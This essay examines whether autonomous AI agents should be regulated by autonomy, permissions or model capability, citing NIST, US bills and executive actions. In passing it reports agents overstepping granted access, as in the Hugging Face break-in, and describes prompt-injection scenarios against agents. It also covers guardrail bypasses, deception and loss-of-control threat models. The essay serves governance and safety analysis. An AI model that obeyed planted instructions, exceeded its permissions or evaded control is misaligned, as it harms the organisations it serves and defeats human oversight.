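# Whether autonomous AI systems can be regulated differently from models that only answer queries

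## How an autonomous AI system differs from one that answers queries

An AI chatbot answers a question and leaves the person who asked to act on the answer. An AI agent takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out with software tools, often with nobody approving each step. The same underlying model can do both. Governments now have to decide whether agents need their own rules, and the choice matters most where a mistake or an attack could endanger national security. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the bill seeks national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks. The European Commission, by contrast, treats agents as falling under the existing categories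 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Model and system

Law and engineering need to distinguish AI models from AI systems, although ordinary speech calls both "the AI". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found that many blurred the distinction. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers, mostly called weights, that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterwards) and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that joins the parts. By these definitions, a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts in front of every conversation) is part of the system, as is a database of company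 documents that the software searches before the model answers.

A model only turns input into output, and another component has to act on that output to affect the world. Sun and colleagues criticize the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definitions both the EU and US standards writers borrowed, for writing in 2022 that a model can "interact" with its environment. They argue that the capacity to act belongs to the system. The AI Act makes the same distinction in recital 97, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

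The distinction mattered when a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene material the application produced. The court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because components added to the model had drawn the material out of it.

### The agent loop

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools and discretion in using them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness, which runs a repeated loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and a scaffold, which supplies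 tools and memory. Here, "scaffold" refers to both. Under the Australian report's definition, software without the loop is not an agent, however good its model is.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. The user types a goal, such as a request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold adds this to a much longer prompt that lists the available tools, the folders the agent may write to and the occasions on which it must ask the user first. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. In the example, it requests a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which uses the result to produce the next step. One of the tools records a plan, which the model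 can revise as it works. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call, which gives control back to the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of such calls, and nobody writes the sequence in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system whose language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, so two runs of the same task may take different paths. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say that the user keeps "goal autonomy", since only a person sets the goal, and grants the agent "solution autonomy", the choice of means.

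Beyond this core, definitions vary. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares those of two companies. OpenAI's is based on doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's is based on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Singapore's government framework, as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), has a circular definition of agentic AI as systems that plan over several steps "using AI agents". EU law does not define an agent, but it includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the words "varying levels of autonomy" as the second element of that definition. Those words cover both chatbots and agents, so they do not distinguish between the two.

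### One flaw, handled twice

Suppose a company's billing software lets any customer open another customer's invoice by changing the number at the end of a web address. An engineer pastes the code into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The model returns an explanation and corrected code. She reads the code and notices that the new check would also lock out the company's accounts department, which has to see every invoice. She corrects this, runs the tests and releases the fix the next morning. She could also have decided that the model was mistaken and done nothing.

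Now the engineer gives the same model, running inside a scaffold, the goal of fixing the flaw and access to the code, the tests and the release tool. The model requests the file, and the scaffold fetches it. The model writes the same twelve lines, and the scaffold saves them. A test fails because of a misspelt name. The model corrects the name and the tests pass, because nobody wrote one for the accounts department. The model then requests a release. Ten minutes after the engineer typed the goal, the invoices are safe but the accounts department cannot work, and she has received a message that the task is complete.

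The model's weights and its mistake are the same in both cases. In the first, a person could reject, change or delay the output before it had any effect. In the second, the scaffold acted on the output directly. NIST uses roughly this distinction to limit its inquiry. It asks for comments on systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the agent system itself, and it excludes chatbots and document-search systems that are not set up to act on their own. In a public comment to the US government, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security think tank, goes further and says that the capacity for autonomous action, "rather than the underlying model itself", distinguishes agents from conventional AI (FDD, 2026).

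That is true of the billing example but a little too simple as a general claim. The loop lets a model see its errors and try again, so an agent often gets further than the same model would in a single reply. But a scaffold around a weak model still produces a weak agent, and developers now train models specifically to work as agents. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress of agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's attempt succeeded and training strengthens whatever worked. This method suits software unusually well because tests expose errors quickly, but it suits law and long-range planning badly.

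When an AI system only answers queries, a person decides what to do with its output, but that person may not exercise any real judgment. The engineer in the first case did her job, yet Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in her position will at some point simply pass on whatever the AI recommends. They still hold that when AI only analyses and presents information, legal responsibility stays with the organisation, which has to train its staff not to do this.

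### Autonomy, capability and permissions

An agent's autonomy, permissions and capability can vary separately, and much of the argument about regulation comes from confusing them. Autonomy is how far the system proceeds without a person directing, approving or checking its steps. Permissions are what it can technically access and change, such as accounts, networks, code and money. Capability is what the model can do when given the chance, whoever directs it. Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish the same three properties in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, but call permissions "agency". They grade autonomy and agency on five levels each.

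The billing agent can illustrate all of them.

- **Autonomy changes.** The model stays the same, and so does its access, including the power to release code. In one arrangement the scaffold shows the engineer each command and waits for her yes. In the other it runs the commands as they come.
- **Permissions change.** The agent works overnight in both arrangements, with the same model and nobody approving its steps. If it can only read the code, the worst result is a wrong report in the morning. If it also holds the release credentials, customers may wake up to broken software.
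- **Capability changes.** The company swaps the model for a stronger one and touches nothing else. The old model missed the invoice flaw. The new one finds it, and could also write a program that downloads every invoice through it.

Safin and Balta describe two designs that separate autonomy from permissions. A "supertool" has power over official records, but a person triggers every operation. An "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation unattended and cannot alter any official record. They consider both workable even under strict rules. An agent with high autonomy and high permissions has the most potential but faces the highest technical and legal barriers. They also argue that autonomy and permissions, though distinct, constrain each other in practice, because the less chance a person has to catch errors, the narrower the permissions must be for the agent to work reliably. How narrow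 depends on the model's capability.

An agent's instructions are easily mistaken for limits on what it can do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* lists "internal guardrails" as one part of an agent, meaning checks that developers instruct the agent to apply to its own behaviour. But if the billing agent has working release credentials, it can still release on a Friday even when instructed never to do so. Technical limits may also have gaps. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox, a confined area in which commands run, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions, so an owner who wants to know everything such an agent can reach has to check more than one place.

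### Degrees of approval

Most agents in use fall somewhere between the engineer's chat window and the unattended release. Under the tightest arrangement, a person approves every step. She formally makes each decision, but a task with hundreds of tool calls produces hundreds of approval requests, most of them trivial, and she soon starts approving them without scrutiny.

Approving only the plan takes less work than approving each step. The agent proposes to read the invoice code, add an ownership check, test it and release it, and the engineer agrees. But her approval may not cover everything the agent does, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If a test fails, the agent may edit a file that wasn't in the plan.

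A third arrangement requires approval only for the acts that matter, in this case the release. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) puts the control at the point where an agent is about to produce an irreversible effect, and leaves its planning alone. Somebody must decide beforehand which acts require approval. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. A draft that a colleague can amend is easy to undo, while a payment or an official filing is not. They also distinguish a fixed checkpoint, which stops the work at a set step every time, from escalation, in which the agent decides when to stop and ask. Escalation saves the reviewer time, but it makes her involvement depend on the agent's judgment of its own limits.

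The last kind of oversight is a person who only watches and can intervene. This helps when a process goes wrong over hours, but a stop button does little against a release that takes effect in seconds.

One agent may combine several of these. A company can let it send internal messages freely but require a signature for payments. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes autonomy as something a company grants task by task. European legislators may soon write such choices into consumer law. Under the Digital Fairness Act that the Commission proposed in November 2026, a shopper using a buying agent would choose between confirming every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Even if the shopper chose none, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider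 receives for proposing a contract and obtain the shopper's confirmation of that contract.

### Internal use and deployment

An agent also has an owner and a setting. Reed and colleagues trace a chain from the developer who trains the model, through the deployer who adapts it to a purpose, to the user who sets it to work. None of them sees the whole. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not the job it will do; the user knows the job but may never hear of the weaknesses. (The AI Act uses the words differently: its "provider" is the developer here, and its "deployer" is the user.)

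Sometimes the developer is also the user. Developers run their own models in training, in testing and in daily work, sometimes for months before a customer sees them and sometimes with no intention of selling them. NIST asks respondents how the dangers of this internal use differ from those of deployment to others. A rule that applies only once a company offers a product would not cover internal use, even if the agent reaches other people's computers. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the main driver was an internal-only research model, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own statements.

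### National-security risks and three positions

US and EU texts on AI keep returning to a small group of dangers when they speak of national security, catastrophe or, in the EU's term, systemic risk:

- help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks, or the carrying out of them, from finding a flaw in software to breaking in through it;
- attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply;
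- loss of control, a state in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, restrict or stop it.

NIST says insecure agents could in future lead to harms involving critical infrastructure, weapons or explosives. It considers several ways this could happen. An outsider could hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, someone could have built a hidden backdoor into the model, or a model that nobody has tampered with could pursue an objective its developers never intended. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act covers similar risks from general-purpose models, including problems of control. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can also help decide whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider.

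Some of the listed risks depend on autonomy more than others. Advice on making a pathogen is dangerous even as text if the reader has a laboratory, while loss of control is hard to imagine without a system that acts. Three positions on regulation differ over which of the properties described above the law should target.

Some people want to regulate AI systems by autonomy and permissions, with duties that grow with what a system can reach and change without a person's approval. Others want to regulate by model capability, with duties based on what the model can do, regardless of who directs it or what scaffold surrounds it. A third group would rely on general law, applying the same rules on uses and harms to people and companies whether or not an agent did the work. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that four leading regulators told organisations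 something close to this in November 2026.

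## The case for regulating by autonomy and permissions

People who want to regulate AI systems by their autonomy and permissions can point to the billing agent's mistake, which took effect before the engineer could catch it. Any later step would have built on the error. The first proposals would have banned the most autonomous agents. Later ones limit how long an agent may act unattended, or impose duties based on the accounts, networks and money it can access.

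### Bans on the most autonomous agents

In *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues made an early case for banning certain long-term planning agents, systems that could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) quotes their warning that such an agent could "deceive humans and thwart human control" to reach its goals. Cohen and colleagues argued that testing could not settle whether a particular agent was safe, because a real-world trial could itself cause a disaster and an agent in a simulation might behave well until its developer released it. They concluded that regulators should not let anyone develop "dangerously capable" agents, meaning those trained with enough resources that they might have the dangerous abilities. The proposed ban therefore depended on both how a system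 operated and how large its training run was.

In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues argued, on the basis of autonomy alone, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as users give up control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions calls for such a ban and reports scholars' concern that harms from autonomous AI are both more important and harder to foresee, especially as it becomes difficult to trace who is accountable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that UK law often decides liability by what a person expected, knew or intended. A user who gives an agent only a goal may not have expected any of the steps it takes.

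Other writers looked to the law on self-driving vehicles for something milder than a ban. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes an "autonomy scale" for agents to help courts and lawmakers allocate liability, and draws on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Reed and colleagues say the Act includes what is effectively a driving test for the vehicle. Such rules certify a technology for one activity, and a driving test works because everyone knows what driving involves. But companies can use an agent for almost any activity, so lawmakers who want to regulate agents in general need a measure that applies equally to buying stationery and repairing software.

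### Why Osogami rejects compute thresholds

Osogami, of IBM Research in Tokyo, also fears long-term planners but thinks lawmakers measure the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models above 10²⁶, and SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, used the same figure. SB 1047 included mass casualties from a model acting with limited human oversight among its "critical harms", but it covered only models above the compute threshold.

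These thresholds measure the computation used to train a model. Osogami's first objection is that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation during use, called inference. In tree search, for instance, the system drafts several possible plans, looks a few steps ahead in each and keeps the best. More search can make the agent a better planner without increasing its training computation.

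Agents may also learn from their own plans. If a long search finds a good plan for a task, further training can teach the model to produce that plan immediately. The next search can then start from that plan and go further. Osogami argues that after enough rounds, training and inference are hard to tell apart, and the agent can reason at a high level with little computation.

Osogami argues that regulating by inference compute instead would work poorly, for several reasons. Inference costs differ widely between models, and OpenAI designed its o1-mini reasoning model to be cheap to run. An agent can store a result and use it later, so there is no clear point where one run ends. Several agents may also contribute to a single decision, sometimes by chance.

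That leaves the agent's actions. An agent changes the world directly only through its actions, and its developers usually choose which ones it can take. They can leave out anything plainly dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Osogami is more worried about combinations of individually harmless actions. The billing company might let its agent back up the customer table, create a shared folder, move files between folders and post links in the support forum. A manager could readily approve each of these, but an agent that did them in that order would publish the customer list.

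Safety researchers often mark certain states of the world as unsafe and try to keep the agent out of them. Osogami doubts that anyone can do this for a global catastrophe, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list the conditions that lead to one. The probability that an agent reaches a particular state depends on the state in which it starts and on all the actions it takes before then. A regulator cannot observe the starting state but can read the list of actions, so Osogami would require the list to be safe from any starting state that normally occurs.

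He admits that this standard is demanding. He defends it by pointing to processes that gradually lose all trace of where they began, as a pack of cards does when shuffled enough. He also concedes that real environments rarely behave like this, and calls his approach a practical compromise.

### A limit on unattended steps

Osogami's rule calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. An agent may take T steps in a row without consulting a person once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 steps are strongly acceptable. For example, if agents have a long clean record at 49 steps, the regulator can allow 50, and then 51 once the record at 50 is equally good. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing may consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

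He compares this with the reasoning behind compute thresholds. Experience suggests that models trained with 10²⁴ operations are very safe, so a regulator might accept one trained with 10²⁵, a single step up on a logarithmic scale. In both cases the regulator trusts a system because it differs only slightly from systems with a good record.

Osogami suggests counting as steps the actions that have a tangible effect outside the agent, such as calls to another company's software, and leaving out the words a model produces while it reasons. When several agents share a task, the regulator would treat their actions as a single branching graph and limit its size. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by accident.

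The May 2025 version of the paper describes what developers or deployers would submit:

- a description of the actions the agent may take on its own;
- the longest sequence it may take before a person has to intervene, with an explanation of how they count it;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as test results and past performance.

A regulator would review this and decide whether to allow deployment. The agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit. Developers and deployers who broke the rules would face penalties.

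Osogami first posted the paper in March 2025, writing that sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions "must be prohibited" because nobody could be sure they were safe. By May he had retitled it *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* and presented the rule more modestly, as a baseline for further research. He also accepted training compute as one part of a wider system of regulation. The T−1 rule is the same in both versions.

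The evidence this rule needs is a serious weakness. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them in 3.2 million different sequences of five steps and 64 million of six. Nobody will test all sequences of 49 steps, so the evidence has to be a record of what agents happened to do. But Osogami fears these agents because one could behave well until a date set in advance, in which case a clean record at 49 steps would prove little about the fiftieth. Raising the limit slowly helps most if the danger grows gradually.

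The requirement to describe the agent's actions may matter more in practice than the limit on steps. Osogami says that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. OpenAI's Codex can run commands in a terminal, and a terminal gives access to much of what a computer can do. Read strictly, his condition would probably keep most of today's coding agents off the market regardless of how many steps they took.

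### From steps to permissions

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, proposed a different measure in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, in September 2026. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wanted to ban the development of AI that surpasses human cognition. Tsipursky thought the question was worth pursuing but did not want Congress to wait for an answer, and said it could begin with what agents "are allowed to do in the real world".

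The powers he means are holding credentials, running code, reaching a network, deploying software and spending money. He thinks agents with more of these powers should face stricter controls. He suggests running powerful agents in isolation, restricting their credentials, limiting how often they can act and logging what they do. A person would approve any action with a large effect and have a dependable way to shut the agent down. Serious incidents would trigger mandatory reports and an independent review, as they do in aviation.

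His main argument is that access is easier to observe than intelligence. If the law depends on a benchmark score or a threshold for "human-level" performance, he expects developers to argue about definitions for years while they keep deploying agents. Whether an agent can reach a protected database is a yes-or-no question that an administrator can usually answer. This is an advantage, though an agent like Codex, whose tools have separate restrictions, requires more than one such check.

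### Three agents at one company

Tsipursky contrasts a lighter regime with a stricter one but does not define tiers in detail. The table shows one way to define them, using three agents that the billing company might run.

| Agent | What it can reach | Duties on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Memo summariser | One memo at a time; it returns text | List the agent in an inventory |
| Purchasing agent | A company card and the websites of approved suppliers | Also cap each order and the number of orders per day, require approval above the cap, log every purchase, and keep the means to cancel the card at once |
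| Billing agent with production access | The code, the customer records and the live service | Also test changes in an isolated copy, issue credentials that expire, require approval for each release, obtain independent testing before first use, rehearse a shutdown, and report serious incidents |

Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in text that each agent will read. The summariser opens a memo with a line telling it to send money to a certain account. It cannot send money, so at worst a colleague receives a strange summary. The purchasing agent finds a similar line on a supplier's page and starts ordering gift cards. With a cap of $500 per order and ten orders a day, the company can lose $5,000 in a day, though it can trace the money in its log. An instruction planted in the billing agent's code files could expose every customer's invoices within seconds. A spending cap would not limit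 that harm, so the most important duties in the third row apply before the agent acts.

An agent's tier can change. If someone connects the summariser to the company's email to circulate its summaries, a planted instruction can make it forward the memo to a stranger. The summariser therefore no longer belongs in the bottom row, but the inventory will still list it there until someone updates it.

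Replacing the model with a stronger one, by contrast, doesn't change the tier. That makes the scheme easy to administer, but a stronger model may find a way to gain access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Tsipursky partly addresses this by calling for independent evaluators to test whether agents seek greater privileges, exploit tools in unintended ways or conceal what they have done. Evaluators would have to observe how a model behaves when it has the chance, because a list of permissions doesn't show this.

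### What governments have begun

Officials' steps so far have mostly been about finding and identifying agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Gottheimer and Lawler, would direct NIST to write standards for this. According to a release from Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would explain how an organisation can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems and verify who built and operates each one without relying on the vendor's word. They would also cover real-time monitoring and the power to revoke an agent's access at any moment. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would add the standards to existing federal guidance.

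*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that NIST would have a year after enactment to produce the safeguards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into the way they buy and deploy agents. This is a sensible place to start for national security because it covers the networks the government most wants to protect, but it does little about agents run outside those networks to attack them.

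In remarks that IANS reported, Gottheimer compared agents to cars without licence plates and said the bill would put "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". That overstates the bill, because voluntary standards cannot do this. He also conflates licence plates with driver's licences, which show that a driver has passed a test. Most of the bill's measures would identify agents, as a plate identifies a car. Even so, any system of permission tiers would first need an inventory of agents and what they can access. Lawler made a related argument against slowing AI development, saying that a pause would not "inventory the agents already on a hospital network or a utility system".

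Several of the bill's supporters sell products in this field. They include Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and Infoblox, whose chief legal officer praised the bill for promoting standards built on the internet's domain name system. This helps explain why a bill about regulating agents has industry support, though it doesn't make the supporters wrong.

Reports conflict on whether and when the bill was introduced. Sabin reported on 3 September that the sponsors were introducing it that day, but Gottheimer's office gives the date as 9 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it on 16 September among bills that members had announced but not formally introduced. The House was about to break until after the midterm elections, and other AI bills had made little progress that session.

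A draft from Senator Mark Warner comes closer to imposing binding duties based on access. An agent that can use a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards "must behave in fiduciary-like manner" (Sen. Warner's office, 2026), which roughly means putting the user's interests first. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), agents and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before acting as a user's representative, safeguard the user's data, and keep real-time records that the user can see. Warner presents the draft as a competition measure as much as a safety one. It covers agents that a user authorises to deal with large online platforms, but its method could also apply to more dangerous kinds of access, such as access to power stations.

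Some bills invoke autonomy but set their scope by computing costs and revenue. "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions," said Representative Ted Lieu when he and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Lieu's office says in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* that the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a small firm's agent, even one with access to a city's water supply.

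NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without waiting for Congress. Its three priorities, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, are voluntary standards led by industry, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. Two documents accompanied the launch: the request for information on security, with comments due in March, and a concept paper on identity and authorisation, with comments due in April.

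The concept paper covers the practical side of permissions. Existing methods for logging in to software mostly assume a person or a fixed program, but an agent may run continuously and use several systems in sequence. The commentary raises questions such as whether an agent should inherit all its user's permissions, and what happens when a company cancels an agent's access halfway through a task. For example, if the billing agent has changed the database but not yet released the matching code, cutting off its access could leave the service broken.

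None of this is mandatory, but the commentary plausibly predicts that it will become so in effect, because customers will write the standards into contracts and lawyers will cite them in negligence cases as evidence of what a careful company does. The commentary also cites a survey by the software company Gravitee, in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. If that figure is roughly right, many companies could not yet fill in the table above.

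South Korea has also chosen guidance. On 15 September 2026, the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which operates under the science ministry, said it was revising the "AI Security Guide" it published the year before. According to CNA's *South Korea to develop new security guidelines for autonomous AI agents*, the new edition will focus on security problems that arise when companies deploy agents and will include a checklist for managing them. It may also include controls for "physical AI", meaning systems that interact with real-world devices and machinery. KISA said the guide addresses agents in general and does not specifically target high-performance models like those behind the Hugging Face breach. Of the official measures described here, this one separates agents from model capability most clearly.

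### The burden on harmless agents

Most agents do routine work, and rules based on autonomy could slow it down. If an agent is renaming 10,000 holiday photographs, each renaming counts as a step, and the limit is 100 steps, the agent has to stop 99 times to ask someone whether it may continue. Yet an agent could transfer a company's savings to a fraudster in one step, well within the limit. Osogami accepts that a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous. He claims that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length, which is true, but a step limit would still interrupt long, harmless tasks such as renaming photographs.

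His first answer is that regulators would set separate limits for separate types of agent and could leave trivial actions out of the count, so the photograph agent might never reach its limit. His second is to accept that the rule would slow the spread of autonomy, and he writes, "This is our intention." He argues that people work slowly and on a limited scale, so they can often correct their mistakes before they grow, whereas agents may not leave time for that. The second answer is reasonable if human extinction is at stake. For ordinary software, the defence depends on the first, which requires the regulator to sort agents by what they can affect and so makes the rule largely about permissions.

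Permission-based tiers address the objection more directly because they place almost no duties on the summariser in the table. Tsipursky also claims that clear tiers would speed up adoption, because executives would know which agents they can deploy without much trouble. He bases this on his experience with clients and gives no figures.

Even the rules for lower tiers have drawbacks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* that many ways of making agents visible and controllable may conflict with privacy and security. A full log of an agent that sorts a doctor's email would contain details about her patients, which anyone who stole the log could read. A sensible rule would therefore require less recording where an agent can do less damage, even if investigators would prefer full logs.

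### Dangerous answers

A rule that applies only to agents would not cover a user who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen and does the laboratory work himself. Osogami's own paper describes harm done by people using AI output. Lawyers filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, a professor tried to fail students because of ChatGPT's false claims, and a woman lost €830,000 to a fraud that used AI-generated photographs. A limit on unattended steps would have prevented none of these, because none depended on a long sequence of autonomous actions.

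Osogami's framework does address dangerous text, since he counts producing a document as an action and expects developers to exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves. But "write a document" covers both a memo and instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer who wants to permit one and exclude the other has to know what the model can write, which means assessing its capability.

The better reply is that autonomy rules are meant to supplement other rules. Osogami keeps a role for training compute, and Tsipursky wants limits on agents in addition to whatever Congress decides about superintelligence. Gottheimer has acted on the same view. In September 2026 he also introduced the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency examine the most powerful models before release. Reviewers would have full access to each model and 30 days, extendable once by another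 30, to find out whether it could help someone launch a cyberattack or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*.

This reply answers the objection but weakens one of Tsipursky's reasons for preferring permissions, which was that they would spare regulators a long dispute over how to measure what a model can do. A government that also wants to stop dangerous answers still has to settle that dispute.

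## The case for regulating by model capability

People who want to regulate by capability think that dispute is unavoidable. They argue that if a model can find unknown flaws in software or explain how to make a pathogen, the danger exists whether or not anyone has connected the model to tools. They would place duties on the company that trains such a model. US officials and legislators have tried two ways of deciding which models to cover. Executive Order 14409 relies on a test of what a model can do, while the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, starts with the amount of computation used in training.

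### One model for both uses

If a law imposed strict duties on agents and almost none on query services, a developer could sell access to its strongest model as a query service. A customer could then turn the model into an agent in an afternoon, just by writing a short scaffold that runs the model's commands and returns the results, much as Codex does. The developer would still be receiving and returning text, so its product would look query-only even though the customer was running an agent.

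Legislators could place the agent duties on the customer who wrote the program. That might work for the billing company, which regulators can find and penalize. But a person who wants to break into a hospital's network won't register his agent or cap its spending. In such cases, a rule is most likely to influence the developer, because the developer can restrict access to the model or train it to refuse certain requests.

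Very few companies also develop the strongest models. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those companies can test a model before anyone else has it. Thousands of customers set permissions later, when they decide what to connect, and any of them can change those permissions the next day. A capability rule also covers model upgrades, which permission tiers miss. If the billing company replaces its model with a stronger one, the agent's tier stays the same, but the new model's developer will already have had to assess it.

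Some dangers don't require an agent. A person can paste the source code of a widely used program into a chat window and ask whether an outsider could get in. The model finds a flaw that nobody knew about and writes code to exploit it, and the person runs the code. The person carried out every step, but the break-in is as real as one carried out by an agent. How much the model's answer contributed depends on what the person could have found without it. A textbook recipe adds little for someone who owns the textbook, so a fair test of capability has to compare the model's help with what is already public.

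The weak point in this case is that a model's capability depends on how it is run as well as on its weights. The same model can often do more in an agent loop, so a question-only test may underrate it. Regulators who care about capability therefore have to test models as agents, even if their rule treats agents and chatbots alike. They also have to allow for better scaffolds that someone may write after the test.

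### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this led the Trump administration to consider, for the first time, government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing future models only once they had been "proven safe".

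President Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was milder. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

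The same section required the departments to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let the operators of power grids and banks use a strong model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get hold of the model. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement.

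Autonomy is not a stated criterion in this process. AI agents appear only in section 4, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully. That clause concerns the person using the agent and relies on existing criminal law. Omitting autonomy is a little odd, since a model's ability to work alone prompted the order. The omission may not matter much if the benchmark runs each model with tools and lets it attempt a whole attack, but nobody outside the process can check whether it does.

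After the deadline, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but the administration did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is not classified, though the official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate".

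Secrecy is reasonable to defend because a published hacking test would show foreign governments what US officials consider achievable, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But a secret threshold also prevents outsiders from judging whether it is too high. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points to possible gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in that they concern only cyber capabilities, so they would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

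### The export-licence letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration issued a compulsory export-control directive that blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS also records the directive, but the fullest account is *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, so its details deserve some caution. Mills describes an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mills, the letter covered transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

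Mills writes that a reported way of bypassing the models' guardrails triggered the controls. This might have let someone find unknown software flaws and generate code to exploit them. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

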